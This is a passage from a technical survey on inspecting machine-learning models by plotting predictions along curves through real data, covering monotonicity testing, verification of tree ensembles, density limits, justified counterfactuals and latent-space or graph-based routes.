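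A second loan experiment tests whether a model stays well behaved on a new group of customers. Inouye and colleagues describe this group as low-income customers of a bank that has so far dealt with high-income ones, but they split the data by loan amount. They trained a neural network on 884 loans above 1,000 marks and tested it on 116 smaller ones, with accuracies of 80% and 76%. The least monotone curves for the two groups looked much alike, which they take as a reason for confidence in deploying the model. But a search over 884 anchors has many more chances to find an extreme curve than a search over 116, so similar worst cases may well mean that such curves are more common among the smaller loans.

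To predict how likely a convicted person is to offend again (recidivism), Inouye and colleagues trained a support vector machine on North Carolina records from 1978 and 1980. As the reference g, they used the same model with the person's race switched, so the gap between the two lines is the effect of race on the predicted risk. On the curve they show, this gap varies with the time served and even changes sign, which an average over all prisoners could have hidden. They present this as a simple check, not an assessment of fairness, and they ignore the links between race and the other features. Those links matter when the search finds nothing, because a model that never receives race as an input has a utility of zero on every curve, even if it relies heavily on a feature that tracks race closely.

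The traffic-sign experiment, on the image network described earlier, searches over combinations of image operations. The most sensitive direction for a stop sign changes contrast and brightness together, unsurprisingly, since this gradually wipes out the picture. Rotation is the least monotone direction. Inouye and colleagues also minimised the utility to find the direction that affects the prediction least, which combines contrast and loss of colour. They infer that the network does not seem to use colour. The flat response is good evidence of this for this stop sign, but an octagon is easy to recognise by its outline, and the network may still use colour to tell other signs apart.

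### What a worst case proves

If the score drops anywhere on a curve along which only income rises, that one curve disproves the claim that the score never falls with income, because the plot shows the model's exact predictions. But the curve doesn't show how many applicants have a similar one, since the search picked it for being extreme.

Estimating how common violations are requires sampling cases and counting the violations. *Talking Trees* (2025) does this for its decision trees with an index computed from single-feature curves. The index reaches +1 only when every row of the data follows the expected direction. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, sampled 10,000 random points for each of ten tree ensembles and found monotonicity violations in all ten. The share of points with a violation ranged from 0.61% to 35.45% across the models.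 A worst-case search could find a violation in every one of these models without revealing that difference.

When a search finds no violation, the conclusion depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose an inspector draws 100 applicants at random, checks all their single-feature curves and finds none that fall. If 3% of all applicants had a falling curve, the inspector would have a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of missing them all, so the true share is probably below 3%. If the share were 0.61%, the inspector would miss them all more than half the time. These figures assume that the sample points on each curve are dense enough to catch every fall. The same calculation is not possible for slanting lines, because a greedy search may miss a falling line through an applicant it examined.

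Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, measured how much different searches miss. They trained 90 models with nine learning algorithms on ten data sets and looked for monotonicity violations, which are pairs of inputs where one or more chosen features rise, the others stay the same and the prediction falls. Their own method trains a decision tree to imitate the model, uses a logic solver to find violations in the tree, and checks whether the model has them too. If it does not, the method retrains the tree and tries again. This method found violations in 68 models, a random search that spreads its test pairs widely found them in 58, and an off-the-shelf testing tool found them in 42. All three methods found violations in only 26 models, and in nine models the solver-based method found none, though at least one of the others did. Two of the violations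 that only the solver-based method found were in models from LightGBM, a program they had set to produce monotone models.

### Searching with access to the model's inside

A proof that no violation exists requires access to the model's thresholds or weights. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) translates a whole ensemble of trees into a logical formula. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, with four features each. One expected property is that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk. The solver returns either two inputs that differ only in the strength of shaking and break this rule, or a proof that no such pair exists within the observed range of the features.

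Ordinary boosted trees, with an accuracy of 82.5%, broke the rule. Across the 12 versions of this model that Kumar trained, none of the 120 sampled profiles complied, so the violation was common. Boosted trees trained under a monotonicity constraint were fully proven to follow the rule, but their accuracy was only 69.3%. They still broke other rules, such as the rule that a site far from any free face (a river bank, for example) should not count as high-risk when the shaking is weak. Such a rule combines two features, so constraining the direction of each feature's effect cannot guarantee it.

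Inouye and colleagues ended their paper by asking how to build models for which no violating curve exists. Some designs guarantee one property, monotonicity, by construction, and *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) compares several of them on data that include loan defaults. For models without such a guarantee, checking monotonicity exactly is hard in the worst case. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone as co-NP-complete. A known violation is quick to confirm, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every case in time polynomial in the network's size.

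Many practical cases are easier than that. For a constrained model of 100 trees, Kumar's direct check took 480 seconds. Checking the trees one at a time took 0.6 seconds in total, and this is enough to prove the model monotone because a sum of monotone trees is monotone. Checking individual trees can't prove that a model isn't monotone, since a sum can be monotone even if some of its trees are not.

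Chandra and colleagues use a solver to look for the narrow spikes that an average over the curve would rank low. They define a glitch as three inputs that differ in one feature, where the prediction at the middle input is higher or lower than at both others. Its size is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs, so a narrower spike counts for more. Deciding whether a tree ensemble has a glitch above a given size is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4, but their program solved most cases with up to 1,000 trees in about an hour and a half. In a model that predicts breast cancer, it found a glitch where the predicted likelihood falls from 0.80 to 0.29 and returns to 0.71 while one measure of cell shape rises from 0.0507 to 0.0539. Three oncologists confirmed that this is an anomaly. However, the solver also chose the values of all the other features, and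 in the published example the standard error of the cell radius is −0.6. A standard error cannot be negative, so no patient's record could contain this input.

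## What is gained by passing the curve through real data

The solver that found the glitch in the breast-cancer model could set every feature freely, and it returned an input with a negative standard error, which no real patient could have. A curve with an anchor point contains at least one real person's data. How much that helps depends on the other inputs the curve passes through.

### One known case

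Most features stay fixed along a curve, so the inspector has to choose values for them. If a curve changes the amount and duration in a loan application with 20 features, the values chosen for the other 18 can change the shape of the plot, as switching the account did in the worked example. Setting those 18 to their averages may describe an applicant who doesn't exist, because values that are each common may not occur together. An anchor supplies 18 values that one person had at the same time.

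The anchor may also have a known outcome. A bank knows whether a past borrower repaid, so it can compare the model's prediction at t₀ with what happened. It can't do this anywhere else on the curve, or for an applicant it turned down. *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models* (Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan, 2021) uses known diagnoses to compare two models that detect glaucoma, an eye disease. On the 399 training patients, a random forest made no errors and a single decision tree made 20. Plots of both models around the tree's errors showed that one patient whose glaucoma the tree missed was very close to the tree's decision boundary, the border in feature space where the predicted class changes. A healthy patient whom the tree wrongly flagged, however, was far from the boundary, so a small change in the two plotted measurements would not have corrected the error.

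Another reason to start from real data is that training penalises a model's errors only at the training points. Two models can therefore agree on every past applicant and still give very different scores to someone unlike any of them. They can differ less close to a training point, at least if their predictions do not change abruptly.

These gains don't extend to the whole curve. The anchor is a real data point, but the rest of the curve may leave the data, as the curve through the hot July afternoon did. A correct prediction at the anchor is no evidence that the model is right where the curve has left the data.

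### Cutting the curve where data run out

Inouye and colleagues deal with this by estimating the density of the training data and shortening the line. They keep a position only if its estimated density is at least as high as that of the least likely training point, and they end the plot at the smallest and largest positions that meet this threshold. In their experiments, they estimate the density with a single multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve in several dimensions.

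Take the two temperatures in the bike records, measured in standard deviations from their means, and suppose that their correlation is 0.9. A Gaussian's density falls as the following quantity grows:

D² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19

Suppose the least likely training point has D² = 9. The rule then allows all points with D² ≤ 9, which form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. From a hot hour at (1.5, 1.5), the feeling temperature alone can vary from 0.22 to 2.48. If both temperatures change together, they can vary from −2.92 to 2.92. Separate limits on each feature would have allowed the full range in both cases.

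With a single Gaussian, the allowed region is an ellipse or its counterpart in more dimensions. It has no dents or holes, so a straight line crosses it in one unbroken interval, and everything between the smallest and largest allowed positions is also allowed. This is no longer true if the density has several peaks. Suppose that the data along a line form two equal groups, centred at −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the least likely training point is 3 units from the centre of its group. The allowed positions run from −7 to −1 and from 1 to 7. A plot from −7 to 7 would also cover the gap between −1 and 1, although the density at 0 is only about 6% of the threshold. Keeping only the unbroken stretch that contains the anchor would avoid this.

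A single Gaussian fitted to the same two groups would not reveal the gap between them. It peaks at 0, in the middle of the gap, and so rates that position as the most likely. The interval is unbroken because of the Gaussian's shape, whatever the data look like. Inouye and colleagues mention that more flexible density estimates could replace the Gaussian, but the inspector would then have to check for gaps.

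The threshold is also fragile because it depends on a single training point. In the temperature example, one faulty record with D² = 36 would widen the allowed range of the feeling temperature from [0.22, 2.48] to [−1.18, 3.88]. A threshold that ignored the least likely 1% of the data would be less sensitive to such records, but some training points would then fall below it. An anchor from outside the training data, such as a new applicant, can also fall below the threshold, and the rule may then exclude the case the plot is about.

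### Networks near and away from their training data

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested whether a trained network behaves differently near its data. They trained 128 networks, each with 20 layers of 200 ReLU units, on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They then moved the input along closed curves and averaged the measurements over all the networks.

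One of the curves was an ellipse through three training images of different digits. It was constructed by mapping the three images to the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane, drawing the circle through the corners, and mapping the circle back into the space of images. Between the three images, the ellipse passed through blends of different digits that didn't resemble anything in the data. A second ellipse went through three images of the same digit, whose blends were more likely to look like that digit. For comparison, a third ellipse had random axes, scaled so that its points were on average as far from the origin as real images, but it almost certainly didn't pass near any real image.

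They measured two things along each ellipse. The first is the size of the network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each class probability pᵢ with respect to each pixel xⱼ:

‖J‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ)² )

The square of the first measure is proportional to the average squared change in the probabilities when every pixel receives a little random noise. The second measure is the number of ReLU units that switch between zero and a positive value from one sample point to the next. Each switch marks a border between two linear regions, which are pieces of feature space where the network's scores, before they are turned into probabilities, are a linear function of the features.

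Both measures dropped markedly near the training images and stayed about level along the random ellipses. Between the anchors, the network was less stable on the ellipse through different digits than on the one through a single digit. That fits the idea that sensitivity grows with distance from the data.

The network's confidence is a simpler explanation for part of the drop in the Jacobian. In their appendix, Novak and colleagues show that if the network's raw scores are about equally sensitive everywhere, the derivative of the correct class's probability p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. A network that has learned its training images perfectly is usually very confident about them, so its probabilities hardly change near them. The number of switching units does not depend on the probabilities, so its drop needs another explanation.

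A model's prediction can also be wrong where its sensitivity is low. Novak and colleagues found misclassified test images where the Jacobian was many orders of magnitude smaller than at correctly classified ones, so a flat response around an anchor may mean the model is confidently wrong.

These 2018 results are for fully connected networks and small images, and later work complicates the findings about linear regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports the distance to the nearest region border from 10,000 random points, drawn to match the mean and variance of each MNIST pixel. Training and test images gave similar results, which suggests that real data was not special in this respect. The distances grew early in training and then shrank. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same two phases in upper bounds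 on the number of regions around training images, test images and two kinds of random points.

More recent experiments followed training for longer. According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), Humayun and colleagues found that the number of regions near the data falls sharply in the last phase of training, while the network becomes more robust to small input changes designed to mislead it. The contrast that Novak and colleagues saw may therefore depend on how long training lasts. Counting regions, or the bends between them, is also a doubtful way to measure how curved a response is, near the anchor or elsewhere. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) examines 1,024 closed paths, each joining a training image to slightly shifted copies of it. Networks with the same density of regions along these paths differed in how far their outputs departed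 from a straight line.

### Counterfactuals with a connection to real cases

When a response crosses the bank's threshold, the model may accept the counterfactual at the crossing because it resembles applicants who repaid, or because it lies in a small pocket of feature space where the model happens to say yes although no real accepted applicant is there. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, proposed a way to tell these apart. A counterfactual e is justified by a training point a if the model predicts a correctly, f(e) = f(a), and there is a continuous map h from [0,1] into feature space with

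h(0) = a, h(1) = e, and f(h(t)) = f(e) for all t.

Here f returns a class, such as "accept", and h is a curve that has a real accepted case at one end and along which the decision never changes. An ordinary plot can sometimes show that such a curve exists. The counterfactual is justified if the score along the curve from the rejected applicant rises past the threshold and does not drop below it again before the curve reaches an applicant whom the model rightly accepts. If the score does drop, a different curve may still justify the counterfactual.

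Nobody can check every curve through a black-box model's input space, so Laugel and colleagues replace the curve with a chain of points e₀ = e, e₁, …, e_N = a, all in the same class and each less than a small distance ε from the next. To examine a case x, they find the nearest training point that the model correctly puts in another class. They sample points uniformly from the ball around x that reaches that training point, and link points of the other class that are less than ε apart. Some of the resulting groups contain the training point. For the others, they sample wider and wider shells around x until each group links to some correctly predicted training point or stops growing.

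They ran this on the test cases of four data sets, using random forests with 200 trees, plus a support vector machine for the Boston housing data. The table gives the share of cases with at least one unjustified counterfactual in the ball around them, and the average share of counterfactuals sampled there that were unjustified.

| Data and model | Cases with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average share that is unjustified |
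|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (artificial), forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston housing, forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 26.6% |

The figures in the first column look more alarming than those in the second because one small pocket is enough for a case to count. They also depend on the size of the ball, which is larger for cases far from other classes. To see how often an explanation would end up in a pocket, Laugel and colleagues ran three published counterfactual methods on the cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 70% of the methods' answers were justified on the iris data, and between 94% and 98% on the recidivism data, where pockets were most common.

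These figures depend on the approximation. A chain can step over a strip of another class that is thinner than ε, which makes an unjustified point look justified, and a sample that is too sparse can miss a pocket. The test suits data with few features, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size and filling a ball takes far more points in many dimensions.

Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals. It divides feature space along a flat boundary, and a straight line between two points on the same side never crosses it. A model that copies the class of the nearest training point has none either, because moving straight towards that point never brings another training point nearer than it. That model fits even faulty records perfectly, so having no unjustified counterfactuals does not make a model good.

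Justification does not keep a counterfactual near the data. Logistic regression may accept an applicant whose income is a hundred times higher than anyone's in the data, and this counterfactual is justified because the long straight line back to a real accepted applicant stays within the accepted class. Laugel and colleagues therefore treat proximity as a separate requirement in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019). They divide the counterfactual's distance from the nearest correctly predicted training point of its class by that point's distance from its own nearest neighbour in the class. For one iris flower, two methods produced counterfactuals with ratios of 0.82 and 12.98, so the second was very isolated. In another iris example, with a model chosen to have pockets, 17.8% of the counterfactuals were unconnected. Justification rules out a change of class on the way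 to a real case, while proximity limits how isolated the counterfactual may be, so a counterfactual can pass either test and fail the other.

### Close to the boundary, far from the data

How easily a small change flips a prediction depends on where the model's decision boundary lies, which accuracy hardly constrains. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) trained only a linear classifier on top of pretrained networks that turn an image or text into a list of numbers. They started from the numbers for a real case, moved in small steps towards the second most likely class, up to a fixed distance, and recorded whether the prediction changed.

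On MNIST, the search succeeded 65 percentage points more often with one network than with another, though their accuracy differed by only 1 point. For film reviews the gap was 19 points with almost equal accuracy, and for chest X-rays it was 27 points. The comparison is not quite fair, because all networks had the same distance limit, and a step of a given length may be large in one network's numbers and small in another's. A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the network and retraining only the classifier. In the most extreme case, which combined film posters with plot summaries, success rates varied by 59 points between classifiers whose accuracies were within 2 points of each other. A bank that retrained only the last step of its model might therefore give applicants quite different advice without any visible change in accuracy.

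Gemou and colleagues explain the differences with two distances. The first is the distance to the boundary, estimated as the gap between the two highest class scores divided by the steepness of that gap. The second is the distance to the 20th nearest example of the search's target class, which measures data support. Using both, they predicted the success of the search on new cases better than with the boundary distance alone, and much better than with accuracy. The first distance's relevance is not very surprising, since for a linear classifier it is practically the exact distance to the boundary between the two leading classes. The second is more informative, because some searches crossed the boundary and still ended far from any real example of the new class.

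All of this happens in the space of a network's internal values, where a point may not correspond to any realistic image or text. Gemou and colleagues also caution that their results may not hold for networks whose layers all train together.

### Leaving the data on purpose

Staying near the data makes sense when the plot is meant to advise an applicant, but an auditor looking for failures may want to move away from it. Inouye and colleagues recommend leaving the data when the aim is to detect bias or to test how a model handles rare, confusing or deliberately misleading inputs, especially where safety is at stake. In their traffic-sign experiment, the training images contained no rotated signs, so the drop in the score at intermediate angles happened outside the data. A density limit could have cut off the plot before the drop, even though a car may well meet a sign that a storm or a lorry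 has knocked sideways.

An input matters if it can reach the model in use, and the density of past data is a poor guide to that. A hospital would enter a negative standard error only by mistake, and a simple check can reject it. But a fraudster can fill in a loan application with values that no honest applicant has combined, and a bank that expands to new customers will receive applications unlike its old ones. A density estimate based on the old customers would exclude the applications that the bank has least experience with.

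A failure far from the data is still harder to interpret, because the right prediction may be unknown. The exception is a change that leaves the correct answer the same, such as rotating the stop sign. An auditor can plot the whole curve instead of cutting it, and mark the part above the density threshold so that readers can see whether a dip concerns ordinary or unusual cases.

### Choosing which data points to visit

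Software for interactive plots has to help its users find anchors worth looking at, and it can do so without the search over anchors described earlier. Hurley and colleagues wrote condvis2, a program that shows how a model's prediction varies with one or two features while the others stay at values the user has chosen. If those values come from a real case and one feature varies, the plotted line is a single-feature curve through an anchor. The program also draws nearby observations on the plot. Each gets a similarity score,

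s = max(0, 1 − d/σ),

where d is its distance from the chosen values of the fixed features and σ is a cut-off that the user sets with a slider. Observations fade as s falls and disappear at 0. In the bike data, moving the fixed humidity to 90% and the wind to 10 km/h leaves a single, barely visible observation, which warns the user that almost the whole line is extrapolation.

With many features, most combinations of values that a user might click on have no data, so the program offers "tours", which are sequences of settings to step through. The simplest tour visits randomly chosen observations. Two others first group similar cases into clusters. One then visits each cluster's average, which may not match any real case, and the other visits each cluster's medoid, an actual observation near its center.

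Hurley and colleagues compared these tours on data sets of 2,000 rows and 15 numeric features, with 30 stops each and σ = 1. For house sales in Ames, Iowa, a stop at a random observation had 16.0 visible observations on average, a stop at a medoid 25.4, and a stop at a cluster average 33.6. For artificial data spread evenly over the feature space, a stop at a random observation had only 1.1 on average, including the observation itself. Real data are more clustered, but the artificial case shows that a stop at a real observation can have almost no other visible observations when there are many features and no clusters.

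Other tours visit the observations where a model's prediction is furthest from the known outcome, or those where two models' predictions differ most. Hurley and colleagues used the first kind to compare a random forest with a simpler additive model of daily bike rentals. All five stops were days in 2012 on which both models were far off, which suggests that both missed something about that year. This kind of tour needs known outcomes, so it could not work with invented starting points. Like any search for extremes, it also favours odd cases, and some of its stops may be errors in the records.

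To make the display smoother, the program can insert evenly spaced steps between consecutive stops. For numeric features, these steps lie on a straight line between the two stops, so they can pass through regions without data even when both stops have plenty of data around them.

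## Curves that bend to follow the data

Suppose a model has two features and all its data points lie on a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The straight line from the anchor (1, 0) to another data point, (−1, 0), has length 2 and touches the data only at its ends. The half circle between the same two points has length π and stays on the data all the way. A density limit would cut the straight line off soon after the anchor, so the plot would never reach (−1, 0). To see how the prediction changes between the two points for inputs that occur, the inspector needs a curve that bends. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, draw the same contrast for counterfactuals, between a short route that crosses the decision boundary outside the data and a longer one that crosses it inside.

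On the circle, the formula (cos πt, sin πt) gives the bent curve directly. Real data have no such formula, so the inspector has to get the curve from a generative model or from the data points.

### Straight lines in a latent space

A generative model has a decoder G, which turns a point z of a latent space into an input G(z). The latent space usually has far fewer coordinates than the feature space. For the circle, one coordinate is enough, the angle, with G(z) = (cos z, sin z). Inouye and colleagues construct the curve in three steps. They find the latent point z₀ that the decoder would turn into the anchor, written z₀ = G⁻¹(x₀). They move away from it in a straight line with direction v. Then they decode every point on that line and send the results to the model:

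r(t) = f( G(z₀ + t·v) )

The anchor (1, 0) has z₀ = 0. With v = π, the latent line from 0 to π decodes into the half circle.

How to find z₀ depends on the type of generative model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns an encoder, which compresses an input to a latent point, and a decoder, which tries to reconstruct the input from that point. The encoder approximates G⁻¹. A normalizing flow consists of invertible steps, so G⁻¹ is exact, but the latent space needs as many coordinates as the feature space.

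Whether a straight latent line follows the data depends on how the latent space is laid out. Suppose a decoder can produce the whole plane, and its latent coordinates are the distance r from the centre and the angle θ. The latent line from (1, 0) to (1, π) then decodes into the half circle. If another decoder produces the same points from their horizontal and vertical positions, its latent line between the same two data points decodes into the straight line through the empty centre. Using angles can also fail, because the latent line between the neighbouring points at 170 and −170 degrees goes almost all the way round the circle.

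### Three directions from a handwritten 1

Inouye and colleagues tried latent curves on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a VAE with ten latent coordinates and a separate network to classify the digits, and used an image of a 1 as the anchor. They then searched for three latent directions using the utilities described earlier, and showed the decoded images beside each plot.

Along the direction where the prediction changed most, the digit gained curves and loops, and the probability dropped steeply. Along the direction where the prediction changed least, the digit kept the relative shape of the 1. Along the least monotone direction, the image turned into other digits, such as a 5 and a 3, and the probability fluctuated.

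A 1 that acquires loops is no longer a 1, so the probability should drop, and none of this reveals a fault in the classifier. A drop while the image still looks like a 1 would be worrying, but the search doesn't target that case because its utility uses only the predictions. The viewer has to judge from the pictures whether a change in the response is justified. Still, every picture is roughly a digit, which would not be true along a straight line through pixel space.

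### Shortest curves under the decoder's metric

Instead of relying on the layout of the latent space, one can measure how far the decoded input moves. Let z(t) be a curve in latent space, and let J be the decoder's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each feature with respect to each latent coordinate. By the chain rule, the decoded input moves with velocity J·z′(t). The square of its speed is z′ᵀJᵀJz′, so the length of the decoded curve is

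L = ∫ √( z′(t)ᵀ M z′(t) ) dt, with M = JᵀJ.

M is usually called the pullback metric because it pulls the distances of the feature space back into the latent space (*Pulling back information geometry*, 2021). A geodesic is a curve that minimizes L between two fixed ends. To find one, *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) represents the latent curve with a small neural network and adjusts the network's weights until the decoded curve is as short as possible. According to *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025), lengths measured this way are the same for any two decoders that produce the same set of outputs, whatever their latent coordinates.

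The metric M = JᵀJ corrects for the layout of the latent space but doesn't stop curves from crossing gaps in the data. With latent coordinates r and θ, M has 1 and r² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives a half circle of radius 1 the correct length, π. But the decoder can also produce points in the centre, so the geodesic between its ends is the straight line of length 2. JᵀJ alone keeps a curve on the data only if the decoder cannot produce anything else.

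Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, therefore use a decoder that returns a mean μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z) for each feature. They design σ to be close to zero near the training data and to grow away from them. The metric becomes

M = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ

where Jμ and Jσ are the Jacobians of the two outputs. On the circle, suppose that σ rises evenly from 0 at r = 1 to 3 at the centre, for both features. Moving towards or away from the centre now has the entry 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 in M instead of 1, while moving around it still has r². The line through the centre has length 2√19, about 8.7, and the half circle still has length π. The geodesic takes a slight short cut. It dips inside the circle to r ≈ 0.94 and has length 3.07. The extra term makes the gap expensive but does not close it.

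Pegios and colleagues look for counterfactuals by moving through the latent space in small steps that make the desired prediction more likely, without computing geodesics. They multiply each step's direction by M⁻¹, which turns it away from directions in which M assigns a large length to a small step. On an artificial surface with a hole in the middle, these routes went around the hole. Ordinary latent steps could leave the data, and a normalizing flow's routes passed through the hole.

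Pegios and colleagues also tested the method on two tables of real data, with 100 steps per search. On census records, where the classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the counterfactuals ended 0.06 from the nearest training point on average, compared with 0.33 for ordinary steps. The success rate was 96%, compared with 99% for ordinary steps. Part of the gain in distance came from the counterfactuals staying much closer to the original person, so they also compared the methods at equal levels of confidence, and the metric still did better. On credit data, the average distance fell only slightly, from 0.026 to 0.021, and the success rate fell from 100% to 92%.

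Staying close to the data did not make the counterfactuals usable as advice. Nearly all of them changed the applicant's age, probably because a decoder generates every feature from scratch. Age was the only feature of the credit data that was supposed to stay fixed, and every method averaged at least 0.96 violations per counterfactual.

### Geodesics between images

For images, the distance in M is itself a problem. Pixel distances match human perception poorly, and a change too small to notice can flip a prediction. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, measure distance inside a second network that has learned to withstand such misleading changes. They divide the curve into T steps and minimise

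E = (T/2) · Σᵢ Σₖ (1/Nₖ) · ‖ hₖ(G(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(G(zᵢ)) ‖²

where hₖ is the output of the second network's k-th selected layer and Nₖ is the number of values in that layer. E is small when consecutive images look similar to all the selected layers.

1. Encode the original image and any real image of the desired class, and join the two latent points with a straight line.
2. Keep both ends fixed and move the points between them until E is as low as possible.
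3. Release the far end and add a penalty if the classifier does not put it in the desired class. The weight of the penalty grows over time.
4. At intervals, find the point on the curve that is closest to the original image and already in the desired class. Make it the new end, fill in midpoints, and continue.

Zaher and colleagues compared the results with those of four earlier methods, including two from Pegios and colleagues, on pictures of animals, faces and plant leaves. The generator, StyleGAN2, took about 140 hours to train on an H100 graphics processor for each data set. For the animals, the new method's average distance between original and counterfactual was 0.31, against 1.75 for the best earlier method, as measured by a third network, also trained for robustness. Measured with an ordinary network, the advantage was much smaller, 0.53 against 0.65. An older method that directly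 minimises squared pixel differences did better on that measure, with 0.73 against 1.14 for the new method. The size of the improvement therefore depends on how far one trusts robust networks to stand in for human perception. Success rates were similar, at 95% for the new method and 92% to 98% for the others.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. They learn the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the data's density, which points towards more likely images. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) builds a metric from the score's Jacobian, so it doesn't need a small latent space. Geodesics between clean images came out badly because the score is very uneven there, probably due to memorised training images. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) instead computes geodesics between noisy versions of the two images by adjusting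 a chain of points, which takes more computation than a fixed formula. *Walking the Score Manifold* (2026) reduces the computation for each new curve by training a network to correct the straight line.

A classifier trained on clean images can't make reliable predictions at the noisy points on such a curve, so the inspector has to denoise each point before plotting the classifier's response. *FiRe* (2026) reports that this denoising takes a lot of computation in an early diffusion method for counterfactuals, and instead trains a model to predict the clean image directly.

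*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) reads predictions along its curves, which a flow model generates for tabular data. At five positions from t = 0 to t = 1, it records the share of cases that a majority of several classifiers puts in each class. Nearly all cases are in one class at the start and in the other at the end, with a mixture in between. The paper interprets the mixture as an unstable region near the decision boundary, but it would also appear if each case crossed the boundary cleanly and only once, at a different t. Plotting the predictions along each curve separately would distinguish the two explanations.

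### Routes through a graph of real cases

The inspector can also do without a generative model and move from one real case to the next. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *FACE*, start from a length that counts sparse regions as longer:

L = ∫ w( p(φ(t)) ) · ‖φ′(t)‖ dt

Here p is the density of the data and w is a function that grows as the density falls, such as −log p. Finding the best curve is hard, so Poyiadzi and colleagues replace the feature space with a graph. Each data point is a node, and a link joins any two points no more than ε apart. The link's weight is the distance between the points multiplied by w at their midpoint. The inspector chooses the minimum score and minimum density for a counterfactual. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, then finds the route to the nearest data point that qualifies. They also describe two variants that skip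 the density estimate and infer sparseness from the lengths of the links.

Suppose twelve data points lie on the unit circle, 30 degrees apart, so that neighbours are 0.52 apart. With ε = 0.6, only neighbours are linked, and the route from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) takes six links with a total length of 3.11. With ε = 0.5, there are no links and therefore no route. With ε = 2, a direct link through the centre is possible, and the route avoids it only if low density there gives the link a high enough weight. If the estimated density is 0.01 at the centre and 0.5 at the midpoints of the short links, the direct link has a weight of 2 × 4.61 = 9.2, while the six short links have a total weight of 2.2.

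The inspector can also delete links that describe impossible changes, such as a fall in age, or changes that a particular applicant rejects, such as a divorce. This would have prevented the decoders' changes to age. On MNIST, Poyiadzi and colleagues linked each image to its 50 nearest neighbours and looked for routes from a 0 to an 8. The route passed through a series of gradually changing zeros before reaching an 8.

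### Comparing routes as well as destinations

A search usually finds several counterfactuals, and comparing them only by their distance from the starting point ignores how the routes to them relate. *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* (Sokol, Small and Xuan, 2025) gives the example of a rejected applicant who could either take a full-time job or go back to university. Starting on one route can rule out the other, so taking steps that both routes share first leaves the choice open for longer.

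To find where two routes branch, they divide each into the same number of equal-length pieces. At each position on the first route, they measure the distance to the nearest position on the second. The routes branch where this distance first exceeds a threshold. The result depends heavily on the threshold. In their illustration, with ten pieces per route, the routes branch after the third piece at a threshold of 0.1, after the fifth at 0.25, and not at all at 0.5.

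Their main measure, opportunity potential, is the share of the way to counterfactual a that also brings the applicant closer to counterfactual b. If z_a and z_b are the straight moves from the applicant to each, it equals

(z_a · z_b) / (z_a · z_a)

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. (The paper prints a minus sign in front, which would give two identical counterfactuals a potential of 0.) Suppose that an applicant can get the loan by shortening it by 4 units, or by shortening it by 2 and reducing the amount by 2. The moves are (4, 0) and (2, 2). On the way to the first, only half the journey also leads towards the second, since 8/16 = 0.5. The whole journey to the second leads towards the first, since 8/8 = 1. An applicant who is unsure which goal is realistic should therefore begin with the second. In a graph, the calculation follows the shortest route to a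 and stops where the remaining distance to b no longer shrinks.

Sokol and colleagues built this into a program, FACELIFT, which takes the 5 or 10 nearest counterfactuals in a graph and picks the one with the highest potential. On the German loan data, choosing among 10 raised the average potential from 0.31 with FACE to 0.65, and the average distance from 2.16 to 2.54. Both also rose on five other data sets. The higher potential is unsurprising, because FACELIFT selects for it. FACELIFT's alternatives may also have been easier to approach together, since Sokol and colleagues describe them only as the counterfactuals it ranked lower, while the other methods' alternatives had to be at least one unit apart.

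Two routes can also lead to the same counterfactual. On the circle, the upper and lower halves have the same ends and the same length, so neither comparing endpoints nor the formula for opportunity potential can distinguish them. Sokol and colleagues use a separate measure that adds up the differences between corresponding pieces of the two routes. The model may respond differently to inputs on the two halves, so an inspector should plot its responses along both.

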